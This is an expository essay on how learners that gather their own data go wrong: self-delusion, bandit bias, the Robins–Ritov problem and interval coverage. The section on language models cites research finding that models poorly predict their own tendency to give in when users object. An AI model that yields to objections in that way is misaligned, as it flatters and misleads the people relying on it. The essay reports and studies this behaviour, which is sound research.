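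All the extra information therefore comes from assuming that whoever set the threshold already knew the effect to within about 0.1, in which case there was little need for a trial. It is reasonable to make the weaker assumption that a team may design its trial around earlier results it has seen. A reader whose prior leaves those results out can then learn something from the design. Kristensen and Parner suggest asking clinicians both what effect they expect and what observed effect would lead them to stop, to check whether the two answers are consistent.

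### Taking one's own guess as evidence

The opposite error occurs when a learner treats its own action as if a better-informed person had chosen it. The standard small example is the prize-or-frog problem from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021). A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. Someone builds a probability model from records of the expert's choices, then uses it to choose a box without being told where the prize is.

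Suppose a model is trained on records of an expert who knew which of two boxes held a prize and opened that box. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1, and then updates on this action. In the records, the prize was always in box 1 when the expert opened it, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1. The model therefore assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, when the correct probability is 1/2. If the box turns out to hold a frog, the model has assigned probability zero to what it observes, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

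Ortega and colleagues call this "self-delusion", and compare two formulas for the belief after an action and its result:

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) × P(a | θ′) × P(o | θ′, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) × P(o | θ′, a)

Updating on an expert's action differs from updating on the model's own action only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. The calculation includes this term when the expert acts but not when the model acts, because the model chose without knowing θ.

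The notation do(a), from the theory of causation, means that somebody set the action from outside. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with a farmer's sprinkler. The season influences both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs, so seeing the sprinkler on is evidence about the season and therefore about the rain. Someone who turns the sprinkler on by hand learns nothing about either. To calculate the effect of such an intervention, we delete the term for how the sprinkler normally depends on the season and keep the other terms unchanged.

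The second formula is the one from the cancellation argument, with θ in place of H. It is ordinary Bayesian updating with the right probability for the action. The model in effect tossed a coin, so it had a 1/2 chance of opening box 1 wherever the prize was, and that factor cancels. Ortega and colleagues note that engineers who design controllers usually avoid the error without thinking about it, because they never assign probabilities to the controller's actions.

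Using the do-operator requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the model would be correct to assign probability 1 to the prize being in the box it chose.

### Why failure can strengthen the delusion

In the prize-or-frog problem, a single look inside the box exposes the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a five-armed bandit, where the mistake can persist. One arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25% each. An expert who knows the best arm chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitates the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best.

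If the model counts its own choice as evidence, choosing arm 3 multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payoff multiplies them by 3, and no payoff divides them by 3. So even when arm 3 fails to pay, the odds in its favour double. Starting from a probability of 0.20 for each arm, one round on arm 3 has these effects:

| Result | Belief in arm 3, own choice counted | Belief in arm 3, own choice treated as an intervention |
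|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| No payoff | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In one published run, the deluded model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best and only five rounds gave a reward. A second run settled on arm 2, and a third settled on arm 1 by chance. In three runs of the corrected model, 14 of the last 15 choices were arm 1. Six runs would be weak evidence by themselves, but the arithmetic explains them. If a model already gives a wrong arm a high probability of being the best, an average round raises that probability in the deluded model and lowers it in the corrected one.

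The corrected rule also leads to Thompson sampling. To imitate the expert without knowing θ, the model should take each action with probability

Σ P(a | θ) × P(θ | do(past actions), past results)

The easiest way to do this is to draw one value of θ from the posterior and then take the action the expert would take if that value were true. When the expert always takes the best action, this is exactly Thompson sampling. If the expert sometimes takes other actions, as in the simulation, the model copies those too.

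The two formulas agree if the learner already knows θ, because its own action then adds no information about θ. They differ only slightly if the observations nearly identify the task, as when a driver's camera shows the whole road and the expert had no other information. They differ most when the expert relied on information the model never receives and the model's own observations do little to identify the task.

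### Text that a model reads back

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, including any words it has already written. Ortega and colleagues argue that those words are actions and should be treated as interventions. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers usually know the menu, so a model that has produced the same sentence by chance may go on to treat it as an informed person's report. If the model's output later enters the training data, retraining will reinforce whatever it happened to say.

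The proposed remedy is to let the model act during training and have an expert show, at each step, what the expert would have done instead. The model then learns the expert's choices in situations that its own guesses created. Recordings of experts are not enough, because once the model departs from what the expert did, the recording no longer shows what would have followed.

More recent experiments bear on whether language models can make the distinction. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) points out that in pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict existing text, a model can't affect what it will see next and so has no incentive to recognise its own output. The paper presents evidence that models do recognise and react to their own text after post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants. They may do this partly through an internal signal of how surprising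 the input is, which influences how widely the model spreads its next predictions. The correction requires this ability, because a model can't treat its own words differently from a user's unless it can tell them apart. The ability isn't enough on its own, since a model could recognise a sentence as its own and still put too much trust in it.

### When an action really is evidence

A learner can get evidence from its own action if it doesn't know why it acted. A greedy learner that has forgotten its first two results but sees that it is pulling arm 2 can correctly infer that arm 1 failed. Treating that action as an intervention would discard this evidence.

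An action can also be evidence about the agent. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked language models to predict how often they would behave in ways such as giving in when a user objects, and compared the answers with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04. When the models saw the exact test items it rose to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. An agent with so little inside knowledge of its own tendencies could learn about them by watching what it does, though this would not justify conclusions about which box has the prize.

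The remaining case is an agent whose action somebody predicted. Suppose a forecaster who is right 90% of the time puts a prize in whichever of two boxes they expect the agent to open. An agent that has just opened box 1 should be 90% confident of finding the prize there, and over many repetitions it will find it 90% of the time. The do-formula gives 50%, because it leaves out the link between the agent's character and the forecaster's decision. The 50% figure would be correct if the agent had chosen by tossing a coin the forecaster couldn't predict. In Newcomb's problem, philosophers still argue over whether an agent may rely on such a link when deciding what to do, but what it should believe after choosing is less controversial.

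### The Robins–Ritov objection

So far the policy has mattered only when the record was incomplete or the model of the action was wrong. In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov raised a more awkward objection with a problem in which the choices are ignorable and the selection probabilities are known exactly, yet a Bayesian who ignores those probabilities can still reach a badly wrong answer. Larry Wasserman's simplified version of 2004 made the problem famous.

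For example, suppose a news site wants to know what share of readers would click a headline, averaged over 100,000 equally common types of reader. Only a thousand readers arrive, so the site never sees most types. It shows the headline with probability 0.9 to readers from half of the types and with probability 0.1 to readers from the other half. Unknown to the site, click rates average 0.7 in the first half and 0.3 in the second, so the true overall average is 0.5.

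A typical result would be 450 showings to the first group, with 315 clicks, and 50 to the second, with 15 clicks. The plain average is 330/500 = 0.66, which is far too high. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from survey sampling, divides each click by the probability that the site would show that reader the headline:

(315/0.9 + 15/0.1) / 1,000 = (350 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.50

The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are known and are the same under every hypothesis about click rates, so they cancel from Bayes' rule. Wasserman's verdict, quoted in *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026), was that "Bayesians are slaves to the likelihood function." A Bayesian who gives each type its own independent prior learns almost nothing about the overall average, because nearly all types remain unseen. One who assumes that the types share an unknown common average applies the observed rate to the unseen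 types and estimates about 0.66.

The weighted estimate works for every pattern of click rates, with a variance of at most 1/(nδ²), where n is the number of readers and δ is a lower limit on the selection probabilities. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts Robins and Ritov's proof that no method obeying the likelihood principle can be uniformly consistent in this kind of problem. For such a method, no sample size guarantees a small error for all possible patterns at once.

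### What Bayesians reply

Some Bayesians answer that weighting isn't very good either. Datta and Polson retell a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. The owner wants to weigh Sambo, who is about average, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection, giving Sambo a 99% chance and splitting the remaining 1% equally among the other 49. If Sambo is selected, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If the huge Jumbo is selected, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

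The Horvitz–Thompson estimator can also be noisy in less absurd cases. Datta and Polson simulated Wasserman's problem with 1,000 types and samples of 100, with selection unrelated to outcomes. Longhai Li's 2010 Bayesian estimator, which assumes a common average, had a mean squared error of about 0.005, against 0.023 for Horvitz–Thompson. When the simulation made types with higher success rates more likely to be selected, Li's estimator came out too high. That bias equals the covariance between selection probability and success rate, divided by the average selection probability. For the news site this is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16, the whole gap between 0.66 and 0.50.

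Christopher Sims and Jayanta Ghosh gave a better reply, which lets the prior connect outcomes with selection probabilities. The Bayesian sorts the types into groups with similar selection probabilities and gives each group its own unknown average. For the news site, the group estimates are 315/450 = 0.7 and 15/50 = 0.3, and their average is 0.5. In Datta and Polson's simulation where selection and outcomes were related, a grouped estimator of this kind had the smallest error of the four they tried.

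*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) explains why the original Bayesian answer fails. For a Bayesian, Rubin's requirement of distinct parameters means that the unknowns behind outcomes and those behind selection have independent priors. In a large model, this seemingly neutral prior amounts to a firm conviction that selection bias is close to zero, because two long lists of numbers drawn independently are almost certain to be nearly uncorrelated. If the news site's prior draws each type's click rate independently and evenly from 0 to 1, it implies that the averages of the two halves will differ by only about 0.002, when the true difference is 0.4.

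Linero tested a correction on simulated studies that estimated the effect of a treatment dose, with 200 people and 1,000 characteristics per person. With the usual independent prior, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 12% of the time in one setting with selection bias and never in another. Linero then added the dose predicted from each person's characteristics as another predictor, and coverage rose to about 95%. In a setting with no selection bias, adding this predictor made the intervals about 40% wider.

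Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, accepts that such priors work but denies that they express anybody's beliefs. In his example, someone set the selection probabilities to save money on a different survey, without knowing anything about the outcomes. An honest Bayesian would have to treat the probabilities and outcomes as unrelated. Yet a small accidental correlation between them, of order 1/√n, is enough to bias the estimate by as much as its ordinary random error. Ritov argues that a prior allowing for a weak correlation could express honest beliefs but would not be strong enough to reproduce the weighted estimate, and that a prior that does reproduce it has been constructed to give that answer. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, had made a similar complaint, though they said they had no objection to using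 Bayesian methods.

Linero's argument is stronger where selection probabilities reflect somebody's judgement, as when doctors choose treatments. Anyone who worries about selection bias there already believes that selection and outcome may be related, and the prior should allow for that. Ritov's example is harder to answer because the correlation in it is accidental. A Bayesian can then adopt the weighted estimate only as protection against a wrong prior.

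A learner that keeps its full history is closer to Ritov's case than to the doctor's. It computed its selection probabilities from results it still has, so under its own prior they give it no further information. They are still worth recording at the time of each choice, because someone who doubts the learner's prior will need them to compute a weighted estimate, and they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

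## Why do averages of self-collected data come out too low?

A learner that favours whatever has done well so far tries an arm more often after a lucky start than after an unlucky one. The extra trials correct more of the lucky start's error, so over many runs each arm's average comes out too low.

### The three-trial example, completed

The greedy learner in the three-trial example tries each arm once, then gives the last trial to the arm that did better, or to arm 1 after a tie. It can end up with five different records for arm 1. In the table, the sample mean is the share of arm 1's trials that succeeded. The posterior mean is the estimate of arm 1's chance of success made by a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior, which treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the posterior mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

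| Arm 1's results | Probability | If m1 = m2 = 0.5 | Sample mean | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure only | (1 − m1)m2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Failure, failure | (1 − m1)²(1 − m2) | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Failure, success | m1(1 − m1)(1 − m2) | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Success, failure | m1(1 − m1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Success, success | m1² | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

When both true chances are 0.5, the sample mean averages 0.4375 over many runs and the posterior mean averages about 0.4896. If two trials of arm 1 were fixed in advance, both means would average exactly 0.5.

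The hidden lists give the general formula. If the learner always read the first two entries on arm 1's list, their average would be m1 over many runs. It misses the second entry only when arm 1 fails and arm 2 succeeds, which has probability (1 − m1)m2. The recorded average is then 0, but with the second entry it would have been m1/2 in expectation. The bias of arm 1's sample mean, meaning its average error over many runs, is therefore

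−½ × m1(1 − m1) × m2

Arm 2's first entry alone would be right on average. The learner reads a second entry only when arm 2 succeeds and arm 1 fails, and this lowers arm 2's average from 1 to (1 + m2)/2 in expectation. The bias is therefore −½ × m2(1 − m2) × (1 − m1). Nie and colleagues give both formulas.

The individual results are not biased. In the example, arm 1 gets 1.75 trials per run on average and 0.875 successes, which is exactly half, so dividing total successes by total trials over many runs gives the right answer. The error comes from averaging the runs' averages. This gives a run with one trial the same weight as a run with two, and every one-trial run is a failure.

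Shin and colleagues prove that an arm's expected total payoff is always its true mean times its expected number of trials, provided that number is finite. It follows that

bias = −Cov(sample mean, number of trials) / expected number of trials

The covariance, Cov, is positive if high averages tend to go with many trials. For arm 1 it is about 0.109, and dividing by 1.75 gives the shortfall of 0.0625.

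### When is the bias always negative?

Nie and colleagues prove that, if a policy meets two conditions, every arm's sample mean is on average at or below its true mean after any fixed number of rounds. The first condition, "Exploit", applies to two records that differ only in one arm's results and have the same number of trials of that arm. If the policy would choose the arm when its average is lower, it must also choose it when its average is higher. The second condition, "independence of irrelevant options", is that when the policy passes over an arm, that arm's results don't affect which of the others it chooses.

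The payoffs can have any distribution with a finite mean. With only two arms, the second condition is unnecessary. The bias is zero only if an arm's own results don't affect how often the learner tries it.

The greedy policy, common upper-confidence-bound rules and standard versions of Thompson sampling all meet both conditions. Allowing for uncertainty therefore doesn't remove the bias, though it can shrink it. Shin and colleagues replace the two conditions with a weaker one they call optimistic sampling. It requires that raising any single entry on an arm's hidden list never reduces the number of times the learner tries that arm.

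Nie and colleagues also simulated five arms with normally distributed payoffs, true means from 0.25 to 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1. They ran each of four policies 10,000 times, with 100 rounds per run. If the sample sizes were fixed, at least three of the five averages would be too low in 50% of runs. This happened in 66% of runs under the greedy policy, 67% under Thompson sampling, 74% under an upper-confidence-bound rule called lil' UCB, and 59% under a policy that is greedy except for a random choice 10% of the time.

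The bias in an arm's average depends on how much one result can change how often that arm is tried later. Shin and colleagues ran 200 rounds with three arms whose true means were 1, 2 and 3. Under their upper-confidence-bound rule, the biases were −0.29, −0.36 and −0.006, respectively. The best arm soon had so many trials that early luck hardly mattered. The middle arm's mean was close enough to the best arm's that a bad start could greatly reduce the number of trials it got.

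### Stopping on good news and reporting the winner

Averages can also come out too high. Suppose a learner alternates between two arms and stops at the first success on arm 1. If arm 1's true chance of success is 0.5, its sample mean will average about 0.69, because every record of arm 1 ends on a success. Shin and colleagues call stopping optimistic when a better result never delays the end of the experiment. Optimistic stopping biases the sample mean upwards if the only adaptive choice is when to stop.

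Choosing which arm to report has the same effect. In the three-trial example with both chances at 0.5, each arm's sample mean is 0.4375 on average, but the higher of the two means is 0.6875 on average and the lower is 0.1875. If many companies ran this experiment and each announced the success rate of its better-performing arm, the announced rates would be too high on average, even though each arm's sample mean is too low on average over the same runs.

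When an experiment combines all three kinds of choice, the net bias can go either way. Shin and colleagues show that when lil' UCB is used to find the best arm, the average it reports is biased upwards, whatever the payoff distributions. The method stops once one arm has had a set multiple of the trials of all the others combined, and reports that arm.

Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper, *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, misleading for practitioners, since the paper's theorem covers only an arm and a stopping time fixed in advance. The complaint is fair, because many people who run such experiments care mainly about the winner, which may perform worse than they expected when they put it to use.

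The direction of the bias can also depend on which outcomes a reader looks at. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* considers a company that tests a prototype until its average revenue crosses an upper boundary or time runs out. In a simulation of such a test, the bias was +0.22 over all runs, +0.75 in runs that crossed the boundary, and −0.16 in those that ran out of time. The rejected prototypes were therefore better on average than they looked, though someone who knew only the overall figure might conclude that they were even worse.

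### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists described the downward bias before the recent work on bandits. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They argued that people and firms can seem averse to risk and change just because they repeat what has worked. One bad experience can make them stop trying an unfamiliar option, whereas a familiar option has a longer record to offset a bad result.

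Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who takes two readings from a normal distribution with mean 0. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more readings, and otherwise only one more. After a first average of +1, the expected final average is 1/6, but after a first average of −1 it is −2/3. The learner never abandons the option, but taking fewer readings after a bad start is enough to bias the final average downward. With a standard deviation of 1, the bias is −0.141, and 59% of learners end with an average below zero. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is −0.705, five times as large. So if two options are equally good on average, the more variable one will tend to look worse, and a learner with no dislike of risk may appear to avoid it.

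Denrell has used the same mechanism to explain discrimination and in-group bias. People keep meeting members of their own group whether or not they like them, which gives bad first impressions a chance to improve. They can avoid outsiders who made a bad first impression, so those impressions last.

An experiment on trust supports this account. Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning, in work summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game with money. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Participants who learned how every stranger would have behaved were less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted.

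Denrell and March note that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias, because the learner is slower to drop an option. But the learner also takes longer to drop options that really are bad.

### Four groups with no differences

*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) tested whether choosing whom to meet could create stereotypes about groups that do not differ. Participants played a game set in a fictional city with four groups of inhabitants. In each of 40 rounds, they met one person, who might help them earn a point worth one cent. Members of every group helped 90% of the time. Afterwards, participants estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would help.

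The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions. In the main comparison, 55 people chose whom to meet and 45 met ten members of each group, assigned by the program. The choosers spent about half their rounds with one favourite group. Ranked from best to worst, the average estimates were:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose whom to meet | 86 | 67 | 57 | 42 |
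| Met people at random | 93 | 88 | 83 | 76 |

Ranking noisy estimates always produces some spread, as the second row shows, so the evidence is the difference between the rows. The choosers saw larger differences between the groups, and their average estimate across all four was 63, versus 85 for the others.

A second experiment, with 2,005 participants, found a smaller effect. The choosers' estimates ran from 84 down to 52, and the random group's from 90 to 68. A third group of participants made no choices but watched the same sequence of people and results that a chooser had seen. Their estimates ran from 89 to 54, so the skewed data were enough to create the difference even when participants had no sense of control.

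These estimates were probably low for two reasons. A group that starts badly gets fewer chances, as in the three-trial example. A participant who began by expecting each group to help half the time, and met one group only a few times, would also underestimate that group for lack of evidence. Bai and colleagues' simulated learner, which used Thompson sampling, started with an expectation of 0.5 for every group and met the neglected groups too few times to move far from it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this starting expectation from the bias in the averages.

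The hot stove effect does not explain all reluctance to try things. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* describes an experiment in which an option became better or worse over time. People who saw only the results of their own choices made good choices in the second period 44% of the time when the option had improved and 67% when it had got worse. For people who also saw what the other option would have paid, the rates were 52% and 64%. The gap was about half as large but did not disappear, so missing information cannot be the only cause.

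The effect also requires people to learn from their results. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, gave people gambles with the odds written out, so there was nothing to learn. Participants took more risks when they knew they would see the outcome. When the experimenters announced this in advance, the difference appeared on the first choice.

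### Is bias for a fixed truth the right test?

Many Bayesians are unmoved by these results. Bias is the average error over repeated runs with the truth held fixed, and Bayesian estimates are usually biased even without adaptive choices. Suppose the prior for an unknown mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner takes a single reading with noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is then half the reading. Denrell points out that if the true mean is 5, the estimate will average 2.5. The estimate is pulled toward 0 because the prior makes a mean of 5 very unlikely, and this pull reduces error on average over the cases the prior describes.

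Averaged over those cases, the posterior mean has no bias under any policy, because of the calibration under the prior described earlier. In the three-trial example, if both chances are drawn from the uniform prior, arm 1's posterior mean and its true chance both average exactly 0.5. The sample mean is still too low by 1/24, or about 0.042, on average.

Denrell adds that more Bayesian learners can end with low estimates than with high ones, even though each has drawn the right conclusion from its own record. With that normal prior and the rule of two readings followed by ten or one, 53.4% of learners end with an estimate below zero, and 57.7% do if the noise has variance 5. Yet their average estimate is zero, and only half of the true means are negative. Similarly, in the three-trial example with the uniform prior, arm 1's posterior mean ends below 0.5 in 42% of runs and above it in 33%.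 Learners with low estimates have few trials and stay close to the prior, while those with high estimates have more trials and move further from it.

This is a good defence for a learner that trusts its prior, but a poor prior does more harm when the learner chooses its own data. Suppose every arm succeeds 90% of the time, as the groups in the fictional city did, but the learner starts from the uniform prior. After one failure on an arm, it estimates that arm's chance of success as 1/3. With a fixed plan, later trials would correct this. But a greedy learner may never try the arm again, leaving the estimate at 1/3. With a prior centred on 0.9 and worth ten earlier trials, the estimate would have fallen only to about 0.82 after the same failure.

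The defence is also weaker when somebody else uses the data. Nie and colleagues give the example of a drug company that runs an adaptive trial to find its best treatment, and outside scientists who later want to know how well the other treatments worked. If the scientists have the full record, they can apply Bayes' rule with their own prior. But often they have only a published average, or they want an estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

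Collecting more studies does not remove the problem. If a thousand hospitals each ran the three-trial experiment with both chances at 0.5, the average of their published averages for arm 1 would be close to 0.44. Dividing total successes by total trials would give 0.5, but only because the true chance was the same everywhere. If the chances varied between hospitals according to the uniform prior, this pooled figure would be about 0.524, because hospitals where arm 1 worked well would contribute more trials.

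### Two remedies

The simplest remedy is data splitting. Each time the policy chooses an arm, the learner takes two readings from it. The learner uses the first to guide later choices and sets the second aside for estimation. The values of the held-out readings don't affect how many readings the learner takes, so their average is unbiased.

Data splitting removes the bias, but half the data do not contribute to the estimate. In Nie and colleagues' simulations of 8 to 40 rounds, its mean squared error, which counts both bias and random scatter, was 1% to 35% higher than that of the ordinary biased average. With the mostly greedy policy, they also tried weighting each result by the inverse of its selection probability. This removed the bias too, but made the error 2.4 to 4 times as large.

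Their own proposal is conditional estimation, which asks how probable the results were given the sequence of arms the policy chose. In the notation used earlier for Bayes' rule, it replaces the likelihood L(H) with

L(H) / P(this sequence of choices | H)

and picks the hypothesis that makes this ratio largest. Dividing in this way allows for the fact that some results had to occur for the policy to choose as it did.

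In the three-trial example, the division removes too much of the data. If the greedy learner gave its last trial to arm 2, arm 1 must have failed and arm 2 must have succeeded. Given that choice, both results were certain whatever the arms' true chances of success, so they drop out of the calculation. That leaves only the third trial to estimate arm 2's chance and nothing to estimate arm 1's. A Bayesian would object that this method discards the evidence from arm 1's failure.

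Nie and colleagues avoid such extreme cases by adding random noise to each arm's score before the policy picks the highest, so a choice no longer reveals exactly what the results must have been. In the short simulations, 2% to 18% of the original bias remained, and the mean squared error fell to 40% to 99% of its original level. In greedy runs of 1,000 rounds, the mean squared error fell to about 1% of its original level or less.

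Much of that last improvement must come from the noise. With two arms with true means of 1.0 and 0.75, noise of that size would make the learner pick the worse arm about 44% of the time once its averages were accurate. The worse arm would get hundreds of trials, whereas a purely greedy learner might abandon it after one or two. With that many trials, even an uncorrected average would be close to the true mean. The drawback is that the learner chooses the worse arm far more often than it would without the noise.

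Both remedies change how the learner collects its data, so neither can repair a data set that already exists.

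## Do the learner's error bars keep their promise?

A 95% interval can be either a credible interval or a confidence interval. A credible interval contains 95% of the learner's posterior probability, so it contains the true value 95% of the time on average over the cases the prior describes, whatever policy the learner uses to collect data. A confidence interval is supposed to have 95% coverage, which means it contains the true value in 95% of repeated runs, whatever that value is. With a large independent sample, the two intervals nearly coincide and both have the right coverage. With self-collected data, they still nearly coincide as long as the learner keeps trying every arm, but their coverage can be wrong, mainly when two or more arms are almost equally good.

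### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

Suppose that readings have normal noise with variance 1, and that the learner's prior for the unknown mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the number of readings is fixed in advance, the learner's 95% credible interval has this coverage:

| Readings | True mean 0 | True mean 2 | True mean 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 78.0% | 41.0% |
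| 100 | 95.1% | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| 10,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

If we drew the true mean from the prior each time, coverage in every row would average exactly 95%. After one reading, coverage varies widely with the true mean, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. After 10,000 readings, this pull is negligible.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalizes this. For a large independent sample and any reasonable prior, the posterior is close to a normal curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value that makes the data most probable, here the sample mean), and the curve's width is the usual standard error. Statisticians say that the prior "washes out" because the choice of prior then has little effect on the posterior.

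The theorem shows that the credible interval matches the standard (Wald) interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The central limit theorem separately shows that the standard interval has the right coverage. When the learner chooses which data to collect, the first result still holds almost unchanged, but the second can fail.

### Does the prior still wash out?

Du and colleagues proved the first extension of the theorem to data the learner chose to collect. For a bandit problem with normal payoffs of known variance, their proof requires that the number of trials of every arm grow without limit and that the prior have a continuous, bounded density that is positive at the true means. Similar results hold for success-or-failure payoffs and for counts.

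The proof starts from the fact that the policy cancels in Bayes' rule. This leaves the prior multiplied by a normal curve for each arm, centred on that arm's average, with variance equal to the noise variance divided by the number of times the arm was tried. As trials of an arm accumulate, its curve narrows until the prior is practically flat across it and no longer affects the posterior's shape.

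In more general problems each observation measures a combination of unknowns, and the first condition concerns the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that adds up the measurements. This eigenvalue is the amount of information in the least-explored direction. Suppose a doctor wants to know the separate effects of two drugs and has given 100 patients one unit of each. The doctor can estimate the sum of the two effects but not their difference, and the eigenvalues are 200 and 0. If the doctor could run two more trials with settings of +1 for one drug and −1 for the other, they would measure the difference directly and raise the smaller eigenvalue to 4. In a bandit problem the smallest eigenvalue is the number of times the least-tried arm has been tried.

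For these general problems, Du and colleagues also require the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue to become negligible compared with the smallest eigenvalue. Many good bandit policies violate this requirement because the number of times they try poor arms grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper therefore has a separate theorem for bandits that drops the requirement.

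The prior's influence can fade very slowly. If an arm is worse than the best by half a standard deviation of the noise, it gets about 74 trials in 10,000 rounds and 111 in a million, according to a formula that Han (2026) proved for large samples in *Thompson sampling*. Du and colleagues also computed the distance between the posterior and the normal curve, using the log of a fashion recommender that ran Thompson sampling, which they treated as an 80-armed bandit. The distance shrank only slowly across 12 million recommendations, perhaps because clicks were rare and there were so many arms. If a greedy learner abandons an arm after one trial, the prior for that arm never loses its influence.

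### Predictable numbers of trials

Washing out concerns the posterior given one record, but coverage depends on how the sample mean varies from run to run. To analyze that variation, statisticians usually rely on a condition called stability, which Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei introduced in 1982. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) states it for bandits. For each arm there must be a non-random number, growing without limit as the run gets longer, such that the ratio of the arm's actual trials to that number approaches 1. Someone who knew the true means could then predict before a long run, to within a small percentage, how often the learner would try each arm.

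This helps because if the learner reads almost exactly 5,000 entries down an arm's hidden list in every run, its average is nearly an average of a fixed number of independent results, so the central limit theorem applies. If it reads 3,000 entries after some starts and 8,000 after others, the theorem may not apply.

A policy's stability can depend on whether several arms tie for best. Han proved that under Thompson sampling, an arm's number of trials is predictable if the arm is the only best one or is worse than the best. If several arms tie for best, each one's share of the trials remains random no matter how long the run is. Many upper-confidence-bound rules are stable even with ties, because their allowance for uncertainty outweighs the noise in the averages. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) credits Anand Kalvit and Assaf Zeevi with an early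 proof of this stability in the two-armed case.

Du and colleagues' theorem does not require stability. When stability fails, the credible interval still matches the standard interval, so it has the same faulty coverage. They give an example from Lai and Wei in which each setting of an experiment is the previous reading, and raising the setting by one unit raises the next reading by exactly one unit on average. The readings then follow a random walk. The information grows without limit and the prior's influence vanishes, yet the estimate's errors never become normally distributed.

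### What happens near a tie

Du and colleagues ran a two-arm Thompson sampling experiment 200,000 times, each time with two batches of 10,000 observations and payoffs with standard deviation 1. They recorded how often the 95% credible interval for the difference between the arms' mean payoffs contained the true difference. Coverage was correct except when the means were nearly equal, where it was too low for some differences and too high for others.

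Zhang, Janson and Murphy had already identified the cause in *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020). The learner splits the first batch evenly between two arms, then gives each arm a share of the second batch equal to the posterior probability that it is the better one. If one arm is clearly better, that probability is close to 1 in every run. If the arms are equal, one leads after the first batch only by luck, so the share varies widely between runs. With large batches, arm 1's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and a larger first batch does not make it more predictable.

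With large batches, the first batch supplies half of the information about the gap between the arms if the second is split evenly, and two thirds if the second goes entirely to one arm. If the arms are equally good, the first batches that show the largest gaps by chance are the most misleading, and they also lead to the most lopsided second batches. They therefore get the most weight in the final estimate, and the interval misses the true gap too often.

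If the arms differ slightly, the most damaging kind of luck can get the best correction. A first batch that happens to hide the gap makes the arms look equal, so the learner splits the second batch evenly, which dilutes the error. For batches of 10,000, the calculation gives roughly these figures:

| True gap between the arms | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% |
| 0.02 | 94.7% |
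| 0.04 | 95.2% |
| 0.06 | 95.3% |
| 0.20 | 95.0% |

Du and colleagues point out that we should expect errors in both directions. Under a smooth prior that covers the whole region, the credible interval must be right at its stated rate on average, so if it is wrong too often for some gaps, it must be wrong too rarely for others.

These errors are small, and a badly chosen prior can easily cause larger ones. But they are worst at a gap of exactly zero, which is where people test whether two treatments differ. A test at the 5% level would find a difference between identical arms about 5.6% of the time. Larger batches shrink the range of gaps in which the problem occurs but do not remove it. With batches of 100, the table would look much the same with every gap ten times as large. Zhang and colleagues also found coverage below 95% with 25 batches, even when the gap was nonzero but small compared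 with the noise.

An analyst who thinks an exact tie is plausible can also put positive prior probability on it. Such a prior has no continuous density, so the theorem no longer applies, but the posterior is then calibrated for a world in which ties occur.

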